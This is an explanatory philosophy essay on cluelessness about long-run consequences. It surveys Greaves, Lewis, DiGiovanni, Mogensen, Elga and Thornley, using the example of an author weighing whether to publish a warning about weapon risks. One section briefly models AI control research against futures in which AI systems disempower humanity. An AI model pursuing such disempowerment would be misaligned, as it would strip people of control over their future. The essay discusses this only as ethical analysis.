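Large effects might still cancel if there were enough of them, half good and half bad. Greaves answers with the theory of random walks. Suppose an act has n independent remote effects, each equally likely to make the world better or worse by one unit. Their sum Sₙ has an average of zero, but for large n its typical distance from zero is

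E|Sₙ| ≈ √(2n/π) ≈ 0.8√n

The typical imbalance grows with the number of effects, from 8 units with 100 effects to about 800 with a million. The author cares about this total, not the imbalance as a share of the number of effects. That share falls from 8 per cent to 0.08 per cent, which may be why people expect remote effects to cancel.

Suppose she knew that her essay lowers the risk by 10⁻⁹, and counted this as 8 lives saved. If the essay also has a million independent remote effects, each equally likely to save or end one life, their sum has a standard deviation of 1,000 lives. The chance that the essay does good overall is then about Φ(8/1,000), or 50.3 per cent. In reality, the imbalance between good and bad effects could easily be larger, since one child's acts aren't independent of each other. Greaves concludes that nobody can be much more than 50 per cent confident that one act will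 actually turn out better than another.

### Why they can still cancel in expectation

The author has to choose by expected value, however, and remote effects may drop out of that. Take a story in which publishing leads, through a chain of delays and conceptions, to a dictator who kills 10 million people in the 22nd century. In another story, the dictator exists because she did not publish. Greaves argues that every such story has an exact counterpart that is just as plausible. If the author gives the first story a credence of c₁ and the second a credence of c₂, together they add

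(c₂ − c₁) × 10,000,000 lives

to the expected value of publishing, which is zero if the credences are equal. The same goes for every other pair, so only the foreseeable effects remain. In the example with a million remote effects, the essay has barely more than an even chance of doing good overall, but it still saves 8 lives in expectation.

The two credences must be almost exactly equal for the effects to cancel. If c₁ is larger than c₂ by one in 100 million, the expected loss from the imagined dictator is 0.1 of a life, which is more than the essay's expected gain of 0.08 in the running example. The author therefore needs a reason to give the stories the same credence, and a feeling that they are about equally likely is not enough.

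### The principle of indifference

The usual reason is the principle of indifference. In Greaves's version, a person should give the same credence to mutually exclusive possibilities that are evidentially symmetric, meaning that she has no more evidence for one than for another. For example, someone who knows only that a friend is about to flip a coin should have a credence of one half in heads. Lenman objected that the appeal to expected value relies on this principle, and that the principle is false. Without it, it would not be wrong for an author to arbitrarily consider the first dictator story nine times as likely as the second.

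The principle runs into contradictions because there is usually more than one way to divide up the possibilities. Greaves imagines someone about to take a book from a shelf where every cover is a single colour. The book is either red or not red, which suggests a credence of one half in red. It is also red, blue, green or some other colour, which suggests a credence of 1/n if there are n colours. Insisting on a natural list of colours doesn't help, because it isn't clear whether turquoise should count separately from blue and green.

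The author would face the same problem if she used the principle to find q, her credence that the essay lowers the risk. If she considers only two possibilities, that the essay lowers the risk or that it raises it, q is 1/2. But suppose she instead lists three ways it could help (alerting someone, prompting research and building political support) and four ways it could do harm (spreading a hazard, attracting rivals, giving false reassurance and discrediting later warnings). Equal credence in each makes q 3/7, and with an effect of 10⁻⁹ either way, publishing loses 1.1 lives in expectation. If she then splits the hazards into data, idea and attention hazards, q falls to 1/3 and the expected loss rises to 2.7 lives, although she has learned nothing about the essay.

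The same thing happens with quantities. If she knows only that the size of the effect is between 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻⁸, spreading her credence evenly over the size gives a 91 per cent chance that it is above 10⁻⁹, while spreading it evenly over the exponent gives 50 per cent.

Eva's *Principles of Indifference* reports that many philosophers reject the principle of indifference because of such paradoxes, and tries to rescue it by replacing numerical credences with judgements about which of two claims is more likely. Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, also objects that adopting an indifference principle usually means confusing risk with uncertainty. A person who has no idea how likely something is assigns it the same probability as someone who knows that the odds are even.

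Greaves accepts that the unrestricted principle is false but defends a restricted one. Almost any true principle is a special case of some false generalisation, so the paradoxes show only that the principle has limits. She adds that medicine depends on this kind of reasoning. A statistician needs a prior to get from trial results to a credence that a drug works, and the standard choice is a "flat" one that favours no answer. Someone who refused to reason this way would have no grounds for following a doctor's advice. Greaves admits that nobody may yet know how to state the right restriction, but she thinks the mirror-image stories clearly satisfy it.

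These stories always come in pairs, because exchanging "publish" and "don't publish" turns each one into its counterpart. If the author divides the dictator story into ten versions with different birthplaces, its counterpart divides into the same ten, so the two sides stay equal however finely she divides them. There is no such pairing between red and not-red in the book example, or between the ways an essay could help and the ways it could do harm.

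A forum post also called *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* argues that Lenman's opponents don't need an indifference principle. It says that saving a child has an expected value of one life, and that our ignorance of the distant future is not a competing reason. The post seems right about who has the burden of argument. But expected value covers all the consequences, so putting it at exactly one life already assumes that the unknown ones add up to zero in expectation. That assumption still needs a justification, which the pairing of stories provides.

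### When the reasons on each side differ

Greaves calls the cases described so far simple cluelessness and considers them harmless. She is more worried about complex cluelessness, which arises between two acts, A and B, under three conditions:

1. There are some reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of A would tend to be substantially better than those of B.
2. There are some reasons to think that those of B would tend to be substantially better than those of A.
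3. It is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

Her main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes insecticide-treated bednets. Charity evaluators rank it highly because the nets prevent deaths among children under five. But a child who survives may live another 60 years and have children, and a fall in child mortality also affects how many children other families have. If the net result is a larger population, there are serious arguments both that this is good and that it is bad. Foreign funding may also make governments less likely to provide good health care themselves, and citizens less likely to demand it. Together these effects could be much larger than the benefit to the child.

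The arguments that the world has too many people are not symmetrical with the arguments that it has too few. One side might stress pollution and the other the number of inventors, and swapping the acts being compared doesn't turn one argument into the other.

The author can apply this test to each effect of her essay. A woman might stay up late reading it and so conceive a different child. She might just as easily stay up late reading something else if the essay weren't published. Such effects are noise, as are most differences between publishing on a Monday and on a Tuesday. But suppose a health minister reads the essay and requires DNA suppliers to check their customers. If we exchange the acts, she tightens the rules because she never read it, which is much less plausible. Exchanging the acts also fails to produce an equally plausible story when a warning about a weapon interests a terrorist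 in it, or when a premature warning discredits a later one.

The evidence for these effects differs in kind. Experiments show that op-eds can change readers' minds, and al-Zawahiri's memo shows that terrorists can learn from warnings, but we can't use either finding to decide how much weight to give the other. Publishing therefore involves both kinds of cluelessness. The noise may well account for most of the essay's eventual effects, but it cancels out in the expected value. The conflicting reasons don't, so we have to account for them when estimating q.

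### Why conflicting reasons don't make q one half

An author who can't weigh the reasons doesn't have to set q at exactly one half. Greaves says that no remotely plausible principle requires equal credence in a claim and its negation whenever the arguments are inconclusive. Such a rule would be incoherent. Suppose the author has inconclusive arguments for and against each of three claims: that the essay lowers the risk, that it raises the risk by less than 10⁻⁹, and that it raises the risk by 10⁻⁹ or more. The rule would give each claim a credence of one half, for a total of 1.5, but the total can't exceed 1 because at most one of the claims can be true.

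Setting q at one half may seem neutral, but it also has definite practical consequences. In the running example, each percentage point increase in q adds 0.16 of a life to the expected gain from publishing. At exactly one half that gain is zero, so the author should not spend a month editing the essay for publication. If she values that month at a hundredth of a life, she should publish when q is above 0.500625, which is less than a thousandth above one half.

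Greaves also observes that people are much less comfortable with complex cluelessness than with real ties. Most people who know that two options are equally good simply pick one. Many would-be donors, however, give little or nothing because they want more confidence that their money will do good, so they aren't treating giving and not giving as equally good.

### Whether the distinction holds up

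Yim (2019) argues in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* that Greaves's distinction between two kinds of cluelessness fails, and that cluelessness is a more serious problem than she believes.

Some critics on internet forums also reject the distinction but draw a more reassuring conclusion. One of them finds conflicting reasons even in the case of the old lady. People who see her getting help may become kinder, and their kindness may spread. It is less plausible that seeing kindness would make them less kind. But kinder people may also give more to charities that save lives, which could increase the population and perhaps existential risk. When another commenter changed the choice to helping her on a Monday or on a Tuesday, the critic replied that people use social media more on Tuesdays, so the good deed might become better known. On this view, the three conditions hold to some extent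 in every real choice, so cases differ only in degree, and ordinary expected-value reasoning should apply to all of them.

Hardly any real choice is perfectly symmetric, as the critic says, but the distinction can still apply to separate effects of an act. In the old lady's case, swapping the acts makes the story about kindness less plausible but leaves the stories about who is conceived as plausible as before. Greaves allows for this by counting an effect as foreseeable, for the purposes of expected value, if the choice changes its probability in a definite way, even if the effect is extremely unlikely either way. The reasons on each side do vary in strength. For Monday and Tuesday, they are so weak that thinking about them is probably a waste of time, but for the essay, they include most of what the author knows about its effects.

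Greaves notes that choosing a degree course, accepting a job and giving up caffeine can all meet her three conditions, yet most people make these choices without much distress. She suggests that either donors worry too much about cluelessness or her conditions don't get to the root of what troubles them.

### Credences that further thought would change

Gregory Lewis explains complex cluelessness differently in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*. Greaves explores the idea that it calls for an imprecise credence, a set of probability functions in place of one. Lewis thinks a person should still settle on a single best guess. In his view, the guess is fragile in complex cases, meaning that further thought would probably change it, while in simple cases it is resilient. Nobody will ever work out which hand movements prevent hurricanes, so there is no point in trying. It is also extremely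 hard to say whether economic growth in poor countries is good for the long-term future, but Lewis would expect his estimate to change if he spent a week on the question.

Two authors could therefore both have a q of 0.505 and have good reason to act differently. If one knows that nothing she can learn will change her q, she may as well publish now, for an expected gain of 0.08 of a life. The other expects that a few weeks of talking to suppliers and security specialists would move her q to either 0.605 or 0.405, with equal probability. She would publish at 0.605, gaining 1.68 lives in expectation, and would not publish at 0.405. Her expected gain from investigating first is 0.84 of a life, more than ten times the gain from publishing at once.

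Lewis builds partly on Trammell's *Simplifying cluelessness* (2019), which also describes cluelessness without imprecise credences. Trammell suggests that a person's guesses are no better than random for some period of thought, which may last thousandths of a second or thousands of years. Lewis argues from the record of forecasters that this period is usually short. In December 2017, for instance, after almost no research, he gave a 10 per cent chance that another EU country would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the eurozone before 2019. No country did, and the forecast earned a Brier score of 0.02. The Brier score measures squared error, so lower is better, and always answering 50 per cent to yes-or-no questions would score 0.5. Lewis's average was about 0.23, and the median forecaster on the same questions scored about 0.32.

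This is good evidence that people can turn conflicting considerations into a useful number, but weaker evidence that they can do so for the essay. Those questions had answers within a short time, and many had base rates, while no forecast of an essay's effect on existential risk has ever been scored. Lewis accepts that nobody can check judgements about the long run directly, and argues by analogy that the same kind of thinking should do better than nothing there. He also says, correctly, that withholding judgement does worse if his guesses tend towards the truth "to any degree", but it is disputed whether they do.

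Fragility explains well why the author should make enquiries before she publishes, but not what q should be once further enquiries can't help. Lewis suggests that if a complex question proved hopeless, the right response would be roughly the indifference that suits simple cases. But matching stories justify indifference in those cases, and failing to make progress doesn't provide the author with any. If her last estimate is 0.505 and no further work could change it, Lewis's own rule of acting on the best guess favours publishing.

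### Considerations nobody has thought of

The author can test only the effects that have occurred to her. In 1990 she might have overlooked the possibility that a language model would learn from her essay, and she is probably overlooking something now. One response is that she has no idea whether the effects she has overlooked raise or lower existential risk, so she should treat them as cancelling out.

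Anthony DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness: Summary of the argument, why it matters, and counterarguments*, attributes this response to William MacAskill and Nate Soares, but the remarks he quotes are narrower. MacAskill is discussing acts that change who is born over the coming thousands of years, and says the chance of doing harm cancels against the chance of doing more good than expected. This is Greaves's simple case. Soares is discussing the probability of an event, such as a cure for Alzheimer's disease existing in 70 years. If he has no reason to think that unforeseen developments will make it more or less likely, he leaves his credence unchanged but expects it to change more in future. Neither remark shows that the undiscovered effects of publishing an essay balance those of not publishing it.

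DiGiovanni answers that not knowing the net direction doesn't imply symmetry. Discovering a new consideration should also change someone's view of the ones she hasn't discovered, which breaks the symmetry.

In a simple model, undiscovered considerations are balls in an urn, each marked "harm" or "benefit". Suppose someone starts out thinking that every proportion of harms is equally likely. Before she draws a ball, her credence that it will be marked "harm" is one half. If it is, her credence that the next one will be marked "harm" rises to two thirds. If she had already drawn 100 of each, one more harm would raise her credence only to about 50.2 per cent.

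Starting with symmetry is therefore coherent, because before the first draw she expects the possible shifts to balance. But she isn't at that point any more, since people have been discovering reasons for and against such warnings for decades. Nor do they draw at random. Suppose that she counts four harms and three benefits so far, and treats them as seven draws. At face value, 57 per cent of considerations are harms. If people notice harms twice as easily as benefits, the true figure is 40 per cent, and if they notice benefits twice as easily it is 73 per cent. (The count itself depends on how she divides the considerations, as it did with the principle of indifference.)

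In a comment on DiGiovanni's post, Robi Rahman welcomed the argument as good news. He wrote that if new discoveries reveal which way our estimates are biased, we should correct the estimates and act on them, in which case we aren't clueless. DiGiovanni replied that the information points in several directions and the overall correction is ambiguous, which he regards as fundamentally different from no correction.

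Rahman's advice works if the author can estimate how much more easily people notice harms than benefits. She could then replace her assumption of symmetry with that estimate and use the urn model to work out what follows. DiGiovanni is right that the author has no good evidence for any particular figure, and that the lack of evidence gives her no reason to return to exactly one half.

*A case for ignoring unawareness*, another reply to DiGiovanni, recommends preferring simple, robust arguments to complex, fragile ones, which would let an impartial consequentialist set aside undiscovered considerations. This could help an author who has a short argument on one side and a long chain of speculation on the other. But the two arguments about the essay are about equally short. An official might read it and close a gap, or an attacker might read it and look for one.

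The assumption that unknown effects cancel out is therefore sound for the reshuffling of births and storms, where every story about a good effect can be matched by one about a bad effect. For undiscovered considerations, it is at best a starting point. Evidence about past discoveries can give the author reason to depart from it, but doesn't settle by how much. Rahman and Lewis think she should choose a figure anyway, while DiGiovanni thinks any single figure would be arbitrary.

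## When one probability is replaced by a range

Someone who finds any single value of q arbitrary can instead adopt an imprecise credence, represented by a set of probability functions called a representor. The reasoning, as Greaves explains it, is that when the evidence doesn't clearly favor one function over certain others, a rational person stays neutral between them and includes them all in the set.

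Suppose the author's functions give q every value from 0.45 to 0.65. She can rule out 0.01 because she can name officials who might act on the essay, and 0.99 because a warning has got terrorists interested in a weapon before. But nothing she knows favours 0.505 over 0.48 or 0.6.

A range can also distinguish not knowing the odds from knowing that they are even. Weatherson complained that indifference principles fail to make this distinction. If the author were sure that publishing and not publishing had exactly the same expected value, a fee of ten dollars would be a good enough reason to publish. If her q runs from 0.45 to 0.65, the fee doesn't decide the matter, because ten dollars is tiny compared with the lives at either end of the range. Hard choices often feel like this. For example, a person torn between two careers usually stays torn when one of them offers slightly more pay.

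### Larger stakes and better evidence

With a and b both at 10⁻⁹,

expected d = (2q − 1) × 10⁻⁹

The expected reduction in risk runs from −10⁻¹⁰ when q is 0.45 to 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ when q is 0.65. Multiplying by 8 billion lives gives a range from an expected loss of 0.8 lives to an expected gain of 2.4 lives.

If the author also counts future generations, the value at stake may be far larger than 8 billion lives. The table compares how this changes the expected value under a single probability and under a range.

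| Lives at stake | Expected gain if q is 0.505 | Expected gain if q runs from 0.45 to 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.08 | −0.8 to 2.4 |
| 10¹⁶ | 100,000 | −1 million to 3 million |

If q is a single probability above one half, larger stakes can make an otherwise small expected gain easily worth a month of editing. If q is a range that extends to both sides of one half, larger stakes multiply the lowest and highest expected values by the same factor, so the lowest stays negative and the highest stays positive. Learning how much is at stake therefore doesn't help an author who can't tell whether the essay does more good than harm.

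Evidence about the direction of the effect can help her because it moves the whole range. Bayes's rule applies to each function separately. The lowest function puts the odds that the essay lowers the risk at 45 to 55, so every function rises above one half if the evidence is more than about 1.22 times as likely when the essay lowers the risk as when it raises it. If the evidence is three times as likely, the range becomes 0.71 to 0.85. A wider range requires stronger evidence: if q ran from 0.1 to 0.9, the evidence would have to be more than nine times as likely.

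### What different rules recommend

Until she finds such evidence, the author needs a rule for choosing when her functions conflict, because maximising expected value no longer gives an answer. There are several ways to extend expected value maximisation, and the table applies six of them to the essay, with not publishing assigned a value of zero.

| Rule | What it requires | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
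| Maximality | Prefer one act to another only if it has the higher expected value under every function | No preference |
| Liberal | An act is permissible unless some other act is better under every function | Both acts are permissible |
| Restrictive | An act is permissible only if no other act is better under any function | Neither act is permissible |
| Supervaluational | An act is definitely permissible or impermissible only if all the functions agree on this | Indeterminate for both acts |
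| Worst case | Compare the lowest expected value of each act | Don't publish, since 0 is better than −0.8 |
| Midpoint | Compare the middle of each act's range | Publish, since 0.8 is better than 0 |

The liberal, restrictive and supervaluational criteria come from Greaves, who asks which of them explains why cluelessness is so uncomfortable. The liberal criterion doesn't seem to. In the story of Buridan's ass, a donkey starves between two equally good meals because it has no reason to prefer either, when it could reasonably have eaten either one. If publishing and not publishing are both simply permissible, the author can likewise choose either and has no reason to agonise.

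The restrictive criterion puts her in a moral dilemma, since whatever she does is wrong. But familiar dilemmas are painful because every option involves something terrible, such as killing or letting a disaster happen, and leaving an essay in a drawer isn't terrible. If both acts are equally wrong and nothing else distinguishes them, she may as well pick one at random.

Greaves finds the supervaluational criterion the most promising of the three. She wants to do what is permissible, but under this criterion there is no definite fact about which act that is. This fits the feeling of cluelessness better, though it doesn't help her choose.

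The last two rules do give a choice, but the result of the worst-case rule depends on assigning not publishing a value of zero. Suppose the author instead compares the total prospects of the world, and has only two probability functions. The first puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 per cent and q at 0.65, and the second puts them at 5 per cent and 0.45. The world's prospects are worse under the first function whether or not she publishes, and publishing improves them under that function, so the worst-case rule now favours publishing.

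Worst-case and midpoint choice are special cases of a more general rule, which gives a weight w to the best end of the range and 1 − w to the worst. Under this rule, the author should publish if 2.4w − 0.8(1 − w) is positive, which requires w to be above a quarter. In this example, choosing w is the same as choosing q, because a weight of w gives the same answer as a single q of 0.45 + 0.2w. So if she had no good reason to settle on one q, she probably has no better reason to settle on one w.

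### Mogensen on ranking charities

Maximality avoids that choice, but it may justify very few preferences. In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) argues that maximality conflicts with many of the priorities of effective altruists, who try to find the most effective ways of doing good. His main example compares the Against Malaria Foundation with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. Saving a child's life is better than granting a wish if everything else is equal, but saving children also has the larger effects on population that Greaves discusses, and nobody knows whether those are good or bad overall.

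If someone's representor reflects this ignorance, the malaria charity will have the higher expected value under some of its probability functions, and the wishes will under others. Maximality then doesn't require her to prefer the malaria charity. Mogensen extends the argument to attempts to prevent extinction by spreading awareness of the dangers of synthetic biology or AI, as the author's essay would do. He thinks we lack good evidence that such attempts achieve their ultimate aim.

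He concludes that we have no compelling decision theory that takes the long-term future seriously, doesn't play down our uncertainty, and still supports the usual priorities of effective altruists. This leaves open which of the three to give up. Someone very confident that funding malaria nets is better than granting wishes could take the argument as a reason to reject maximality.

The forum post *Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen’s Maximal Cluelessness* argues that Mogensen understates our uncertainty because he doesn't account for important considerations that nobody has discovered yet. This omission makes it easier for sceptics to reply that our credences needn't be so imprecise. The post also points out that he doesn't directly argue that maximality is better than trusting one's intuition. This matters for the author, because her intuition might favour publishing even though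 her probability functions disagree about whether she should.

### The argument from unawareness

DiGiovanni makes undiscovered considerations central to his own case. His argument starts from unawareness, which means not having conceived of some relevant possibilities, or having conceived of them only coarsely. He first developed it in a series of posts in 2025. In the version he published in June 2026, DiGiovanni gives it three premises:

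1. To justify preferring one act to another on impartial grounds, a person must in some sense "expect" that an idealised version of herself, who could add up all the consequences, would give that act the higher expected value.
2. If her understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, she has no argument for expecting the idealised version to rank either act above the other, or to rank them equally.
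3. Our understanding of the consequences of any two acts is that coarse, because of unawareness if nothing else.

It follows that nobody is justified in preferring any act to another based on their total consequences for everyone. DiGiovanni doesn't conclude that nothing matters. The author would still have other reasons, such as honesty or compassion, but she couldn't defend publishing by saying it makes the world better overall.

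The first premise excludes bare appeals to a rule of thumb, such as "warn people about dangers". She would have to explain why following that rule tends to produce better total consequences. The second premise excludes exact expected values and the looser claim that people should always go with their best guess. DiGiovanni thinks critics should focus on the first premise and the rejection of best guesses, and he admits he is relatively confused about both.

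DiGiovanni (2025) defends the third premise in more detail in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*. He argues that we can't infer what the undiscovered possibilities are like from those we have noticed, because people who like to act may think mostly of ways acting helps, while overly cautious people may think mostly of ways it backfires.

Even the possibilities we are aware of are broad enough to include very different outcomes. If a government acts on the essay, for example, it might pass a law making DNA suppliers check their customers, or it might set up a secret programme to study the viruses the essay describes. Suppose the law would lower the risk by 10⁻⁹ and the programme would raise it by the same amount. If one probability function gives the law a weight of 0.8 and the programme 0.2, the expected d is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. If another reverses the weights, it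 is −6 × 10⁻¹⁰. So the author could be certain that a government will act on her essay and still not know whether to expect the risk to fall or rise as a result.

DiGiovanni proposes calculating an expected value for every reasonable way of filling in such details, and calling one act better than another only if it is better under all of them. He argues that dividing the possibilities more finely doesn't solve the problem, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features, and each combination is still vague. He concedes that the precise numbers in the set are arbitrary too, but considers this the least bad way to formalise vague beliefs.

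His rule has a surprising consequence when there are more than two options. Suppose the author could instead send a private letter to a DNA supplier, which would save 0.05 of a life in expectation under every function. The letter is better than doing nothing under every function, which rules out doing nothing. But neither the letter nor the essay is better than the other under every function. She may therefore publish the essay, even though only the letter has positive expected value under every function.

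### An AI safety project that could have either sign

DiGiovanni's worked example is research on "AI control", which tries to keep AI systems from doing damage even if their goals are bad. He divides the long-term future into four outcomes: AI systems that have disempowered humanity settle space, relatively benevolent humans settle it, relatively malevolent humans settle it, or something else happens. The value of the research is the sum, over all four outcomes, of the change it makes to the outcome's probability multiplied by the outcome's value.

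In one version, the project lowers the probability of the rogue AI outcome by 0.02. It raises the probability of benevolent humans by 0.01, of malevolent humans by 0.001 and of everything else by 0.009. The outcomes are worth 0.7, 2, −0.2 and 0 respectively, so the project is worth

(−0.02 × 0.7) + (0.01 × 2) + (0.001 × −0.2) + (0.009 × 0) = 0.0058

DiGiovanni then changes the value of the benevolent outcome from 2 to 0.2, which is still within the range he considers reasonable, and the result becomes −0.0122. He does the same with two other sets of numbers, in which the probability of the "something else" outcome also changes so that the probabilities still balance.

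| What changes | Favourable figure | Result | Unfavourable figure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a future under benevolent humans | 2 | 0.0058 | 0.2 | −0.0122 |
| Change in the probability of rogue AI | −0.005 | 0.0005 | 0.005 | −0.0045 |
| Change in the probability of benevolent humans | 0.002 | 0.0010 | 0.0004 | −0.0003 |

In the first row, the sign of V is in doubt, because the future that the project makes more likely may be no better than the one it prevents. In the second, the sign of d is in doubt, because the project might make companies complacent and so increase the danger. In the third, the project lowers the danger from AI as intended, but most of the probability it removes shifts to other bad outcomes, such as a war with new weapons.

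DiGiovanni admits that he made these numbers up, but argues that nobody has grounds for narrower ranges. The table shows only that his ranges include both positive and negative values, which isn't surprising when most of them include zero. Setting every input to the middle of its range gives the project a value of about 0.0019, so the ranges slightly favour it. He also lets the inputs vary independently, which allows combinations that a well-informed person might reject.

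The conclusion therefore depends on how wide a reasonable range can be. In a paper that DiGiovanni quotes, Greaves and William MacAskill say they don't think any reasonable set of probability functions includes even one on which work against AI risk saves as little as 0.001 lives per $100 in expectation. DiGiovanni answers that they greatly underestimate how easily such work could backfire.

DiGiovanni's argument might also seem to imply that we are clueless about everyday decisions, since we are unaware of many things when we make them. Yet we aren't clueless about whether to look before crossing a road. DiGiovanni replies that we understand roads well and have a long record of crossing them safely, so the answer doesn't depend on how we fill in the missing details. We lack both that understanding and that record for the total consequences of an act. This seems right about roads, but many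 decisions fall between these two cases, and it isn't obvious which one the essay's effect on DNA suppliers is closer to.

### Arguments for a single number

Some philosophers think that the author should not use a range at all. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) argues that perfectly rational people always have precise credences. Suppose someone offers you two bets on a claim H, one after the other. On the first, you win $15 if H is true and lose $10 if it is false. On the second, you lose $10 if H is true and win $15 if it is false. If you take both bets, you gain $5 whether or not H is true, so it would be foolish to refuse both.

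The first bet is worth taking if the probability of H is above 0.4, and the second if it is below 0.6. Someone with a single probability will always want at least one of them. But if someone has a range that runs from below 0.4 to above 0.6, maximality permits her to refuse both bets in turn, and so to give up the guaranteed $5 she would get from taking both.

Let H be the claim that the author's essay lowers the risk. The first bet wins $10 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. The second loses $9 if H is true and wins $11 if it is false. Taking both guarantees $1, but if someone's range for the probability of H extends below 50% and above 55%, each bet on its own has a negative expected value at one end of that range. That person could turn down both bets and miss the guaranteed $1. The author's range is too narrow for these bets to cause her this problem, but other bets would.

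Bradley and Steele (2014) reply in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that Elga's assumptions about sequences of choices are too strong, and that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Chandler also defends imprecise credences against Elga in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*. Someone offered the bets can avoid the problem by comparing whole plans before the first bet. She would then reject the plan of refusing both bets, because it is worse than accepting both under every probability function.

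The difficulty comes after she has refused the first bet. Maximality would permit her to refuse the second if it were the only bet she had ever faced, so she has to treat her earlier refusal as a reason to accept it. People often do something because it completes a plan, so this may be less odd than it seems. Elga's case seems to show that an author with a range should make plans and keep to them, which is weaker than the claim that she needs a single q.

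The forum post *Subjective probabilities should be sharp* claims that worries about unawareness depend on imprecise probabilities, and uses Elga's argument to dismiss those worries. DiGiovanni denies that they depend on imprecise probabilities. He models the problem with sets of probabilities, but says his argument doesn't depend on that model.

DiGiovanni also answers a related objection, which he attributes to Gustafsson (2022), that people who can't compare two options are open to a "money pump". Suppose the author has a contract to publish the essay for $10. An editor offers to let her withdraw it, and since she has no preference between publishing and not publishing, she may accept. The editor then offers to publish it for nothing, and she may accept that too, which leaves her publishing the same essay without the $10.

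DiGiovanni replies that the objection assumes a principle called decision-tree separability, which requires someone partway through a sequence of choices to choose as if the sequence had started there. He finds this principle much less plausible than his own first premise. An author who remembers the contract can refuse the last offer. Elga's bets raised the same question of whether such a refusal is rational.

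Another objection, which DiGiovanni attributes to Hare (2010) and to Tarsney and co-authors (2025), rests on principles about deferring to one's better-informed self. Incomparability can conflict with such principles. For example, someone flips a coin to decide which of two envelopes will contain the instruction "publish" and which "don't publish", then adds $10 to the left one. Before opening them, the author should prefer the left envelope, because it is better by $10 under every function. But she knows that once she sees the instructions, she will have no preference between the envelopes, whichever way the coin landed. So she now has a preference that she knows she would lose if she learned more.

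DiGiovanni answers that such principles don't show which act has the better expected consequences, so they give no impartial reason to prefer either. That is true, so the author can't use the principle to decide whether to publish. But the envelopes are still evidence against maximality as an account of rational preference, because maximality makes her preference disappear when she learns more.

A simpler objection is that people who refuse to give a number mistake their discomfort for indeterminacy. Nate Soares imagines a game in which someone holds a gun to your head and makes you name a precise minute. You would hate it, but you would give your best answer. On this view, the author should do the same with q.

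DiGiovanni replies that his complaint is about arbitrariness, not difficulty. A hard sum still has a right answer. But if the author's evidence supports 0.48 as well as it supports 0.6, being forced to name a number doesn't give her a reason to name either. Similarly, the fact that she must either publish or not doesn't show that she has an impartial reason for her choice.

Gregory Lewis and Carl Shulman argue, more practically, that precise credences lead to better decisions. DiGiovanni thinks this argument is circular, because judging which decisions are better on average requires a precise probability distribution over the problems a person might face. His objection is less convincing for forecasts of elections or wars, where scores such as Lewis's measure success directly. But using those scores to support a precise q for the essay assumes that judging the essay's effect on existential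 risk is a similar kind of problem, which DiGiovanni disputes.

### Flipping a coin between acts

In August 2026, the Effective Altruism Forum held a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. It attracted 76 essays, according to Aldred and Tremlett (2026, in *Results*). The judges were Mogensen, DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, whose ideas DiGiovanni had used in his case for the third premise. They gave first prize to Elliott Thornley. Magnus Vinding's essay shared second prize with one on bracketing, which means setting aside the consequences one is clueless about and choosing based on the rest. The judges withheld a further prize of up to $50,000 because none of the essays had significantly changed their minds. Since all three had helped to develop the case for cluelessness, their verdict is weaker evidence than an independent panel's would be.

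Thornley argues that DiGiovanni's conclusion wouldn't follow even if his premises were true, because people can choose at random. Suppose your credences in some claim run from below 0.01 to above 0.99. You can save 100 people if the claim is true, save 100 people if it is false, or save one person for certain. Each gamble saves fewer than one person in expectation at some probabilities in that range, so maximality permits you to save just the one person. But if you flip a fair coin to decide which gamble to take, you save 50 people in expectation at every probability in the range, so you are justified in preferring the coin flip to the certain rescue.

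Under standard assumptions, if an act isn't best under any function, some random mixture of the other acts is better than it under every function. Thornley calls such an act "nowhere-optimal". This argument doesn't apply to an act that is uniquely best under at least one function, so Thornley recommends choosing an act of that kind and avoiding nowhere-optimal ones.

If the author can only publish or not publish, this advice rules out neither option, because publishing is best when q is 0.65 and not publishing is best when q is 0.45. But suppose she could also publish a limited edition, which would have half the effect on the risk, for better or worse, and require extra work equivalent to losing 0.02 of a life.

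| Option | Expected lives saved if q is 0.45 | If q is 0.5 | If q is 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish | −0.8 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Don't publish | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Limited edition | −0.42 | −0.02 | 1.18 |
| Flip a coin between publishing and not | −0.4 | 0 | 1.2 |

The limited edition is never the best option, but neither publishing nor not publishing beats it under every function, so maximality alone wouldn't exclude it. The coin flip is better than the limited edition by 0.02 of a life whatever q is, which rules the limited edition out. The author can therefore reject this compromise without knowing whether to publish.

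Thornley suggests identifying nowhere-optimal acts by comparing each act with slight variations on it. But it is hard to decide how finely to describe the acts. No amount of reflection would convince the author that publishing at noon is better than publishing a minute earlier and a minute later. If those count as separate acts, the test could exclude publishing at any particular time, and might end up excluding almost every act.

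Aldred and Tremlett report that Clifton liked the argument but doubted whether people can tell the two kinds of act apart, and whether they have to prefer the random mixture. The second doubt resembles the problem of the envelopes. Once the coin has landed, the author has no preference between the option it selected and the limited edition, so it is strange that she had to prefer flipping the coin beforehand.

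Clifton's main reservation is that being best under one function is very weak support for an act, since the act may be terrible under the others. For example, staying in a job at a relatively responsible AI company might be best under one function but terrible under another, on which it would be best to leave and campaign for a pause in AI development. Clifton would not let such weak support override other plausible moral views. An author who thinks it wrong to draw attention to a weapon could accept all of Thornley's reasoning and still decide not to publish her essay.

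### Degrees of justification

Vinding rejects maximality because it allows no preference if even one probability function in the set ranks the options differently from the rest. Suppose the author raises the lower end of her range from 0.45 to 0.499. Publishing would now lose at most 0.016 of a life in expectation and could still gain 2.4, but maximality still gives no preference. If she then raises the lower end by another 0.002, to 0.501, maximality requires her to prefer publishing, although the earlier increase of 0.049 changed nothing.

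Vinding thinks that justification should come in degrees. As an example of how to measure it, he takes the midpoint of each act's range of expected values and divides the difference between the midpoints by the sum of the half-widths. For the essay, publishing has a midpoint of 0.8 and a half-width of 1.6, while both are zero for not publishing, so

degree = (0.8 − 0) / (1.6 + 0) = 0.5

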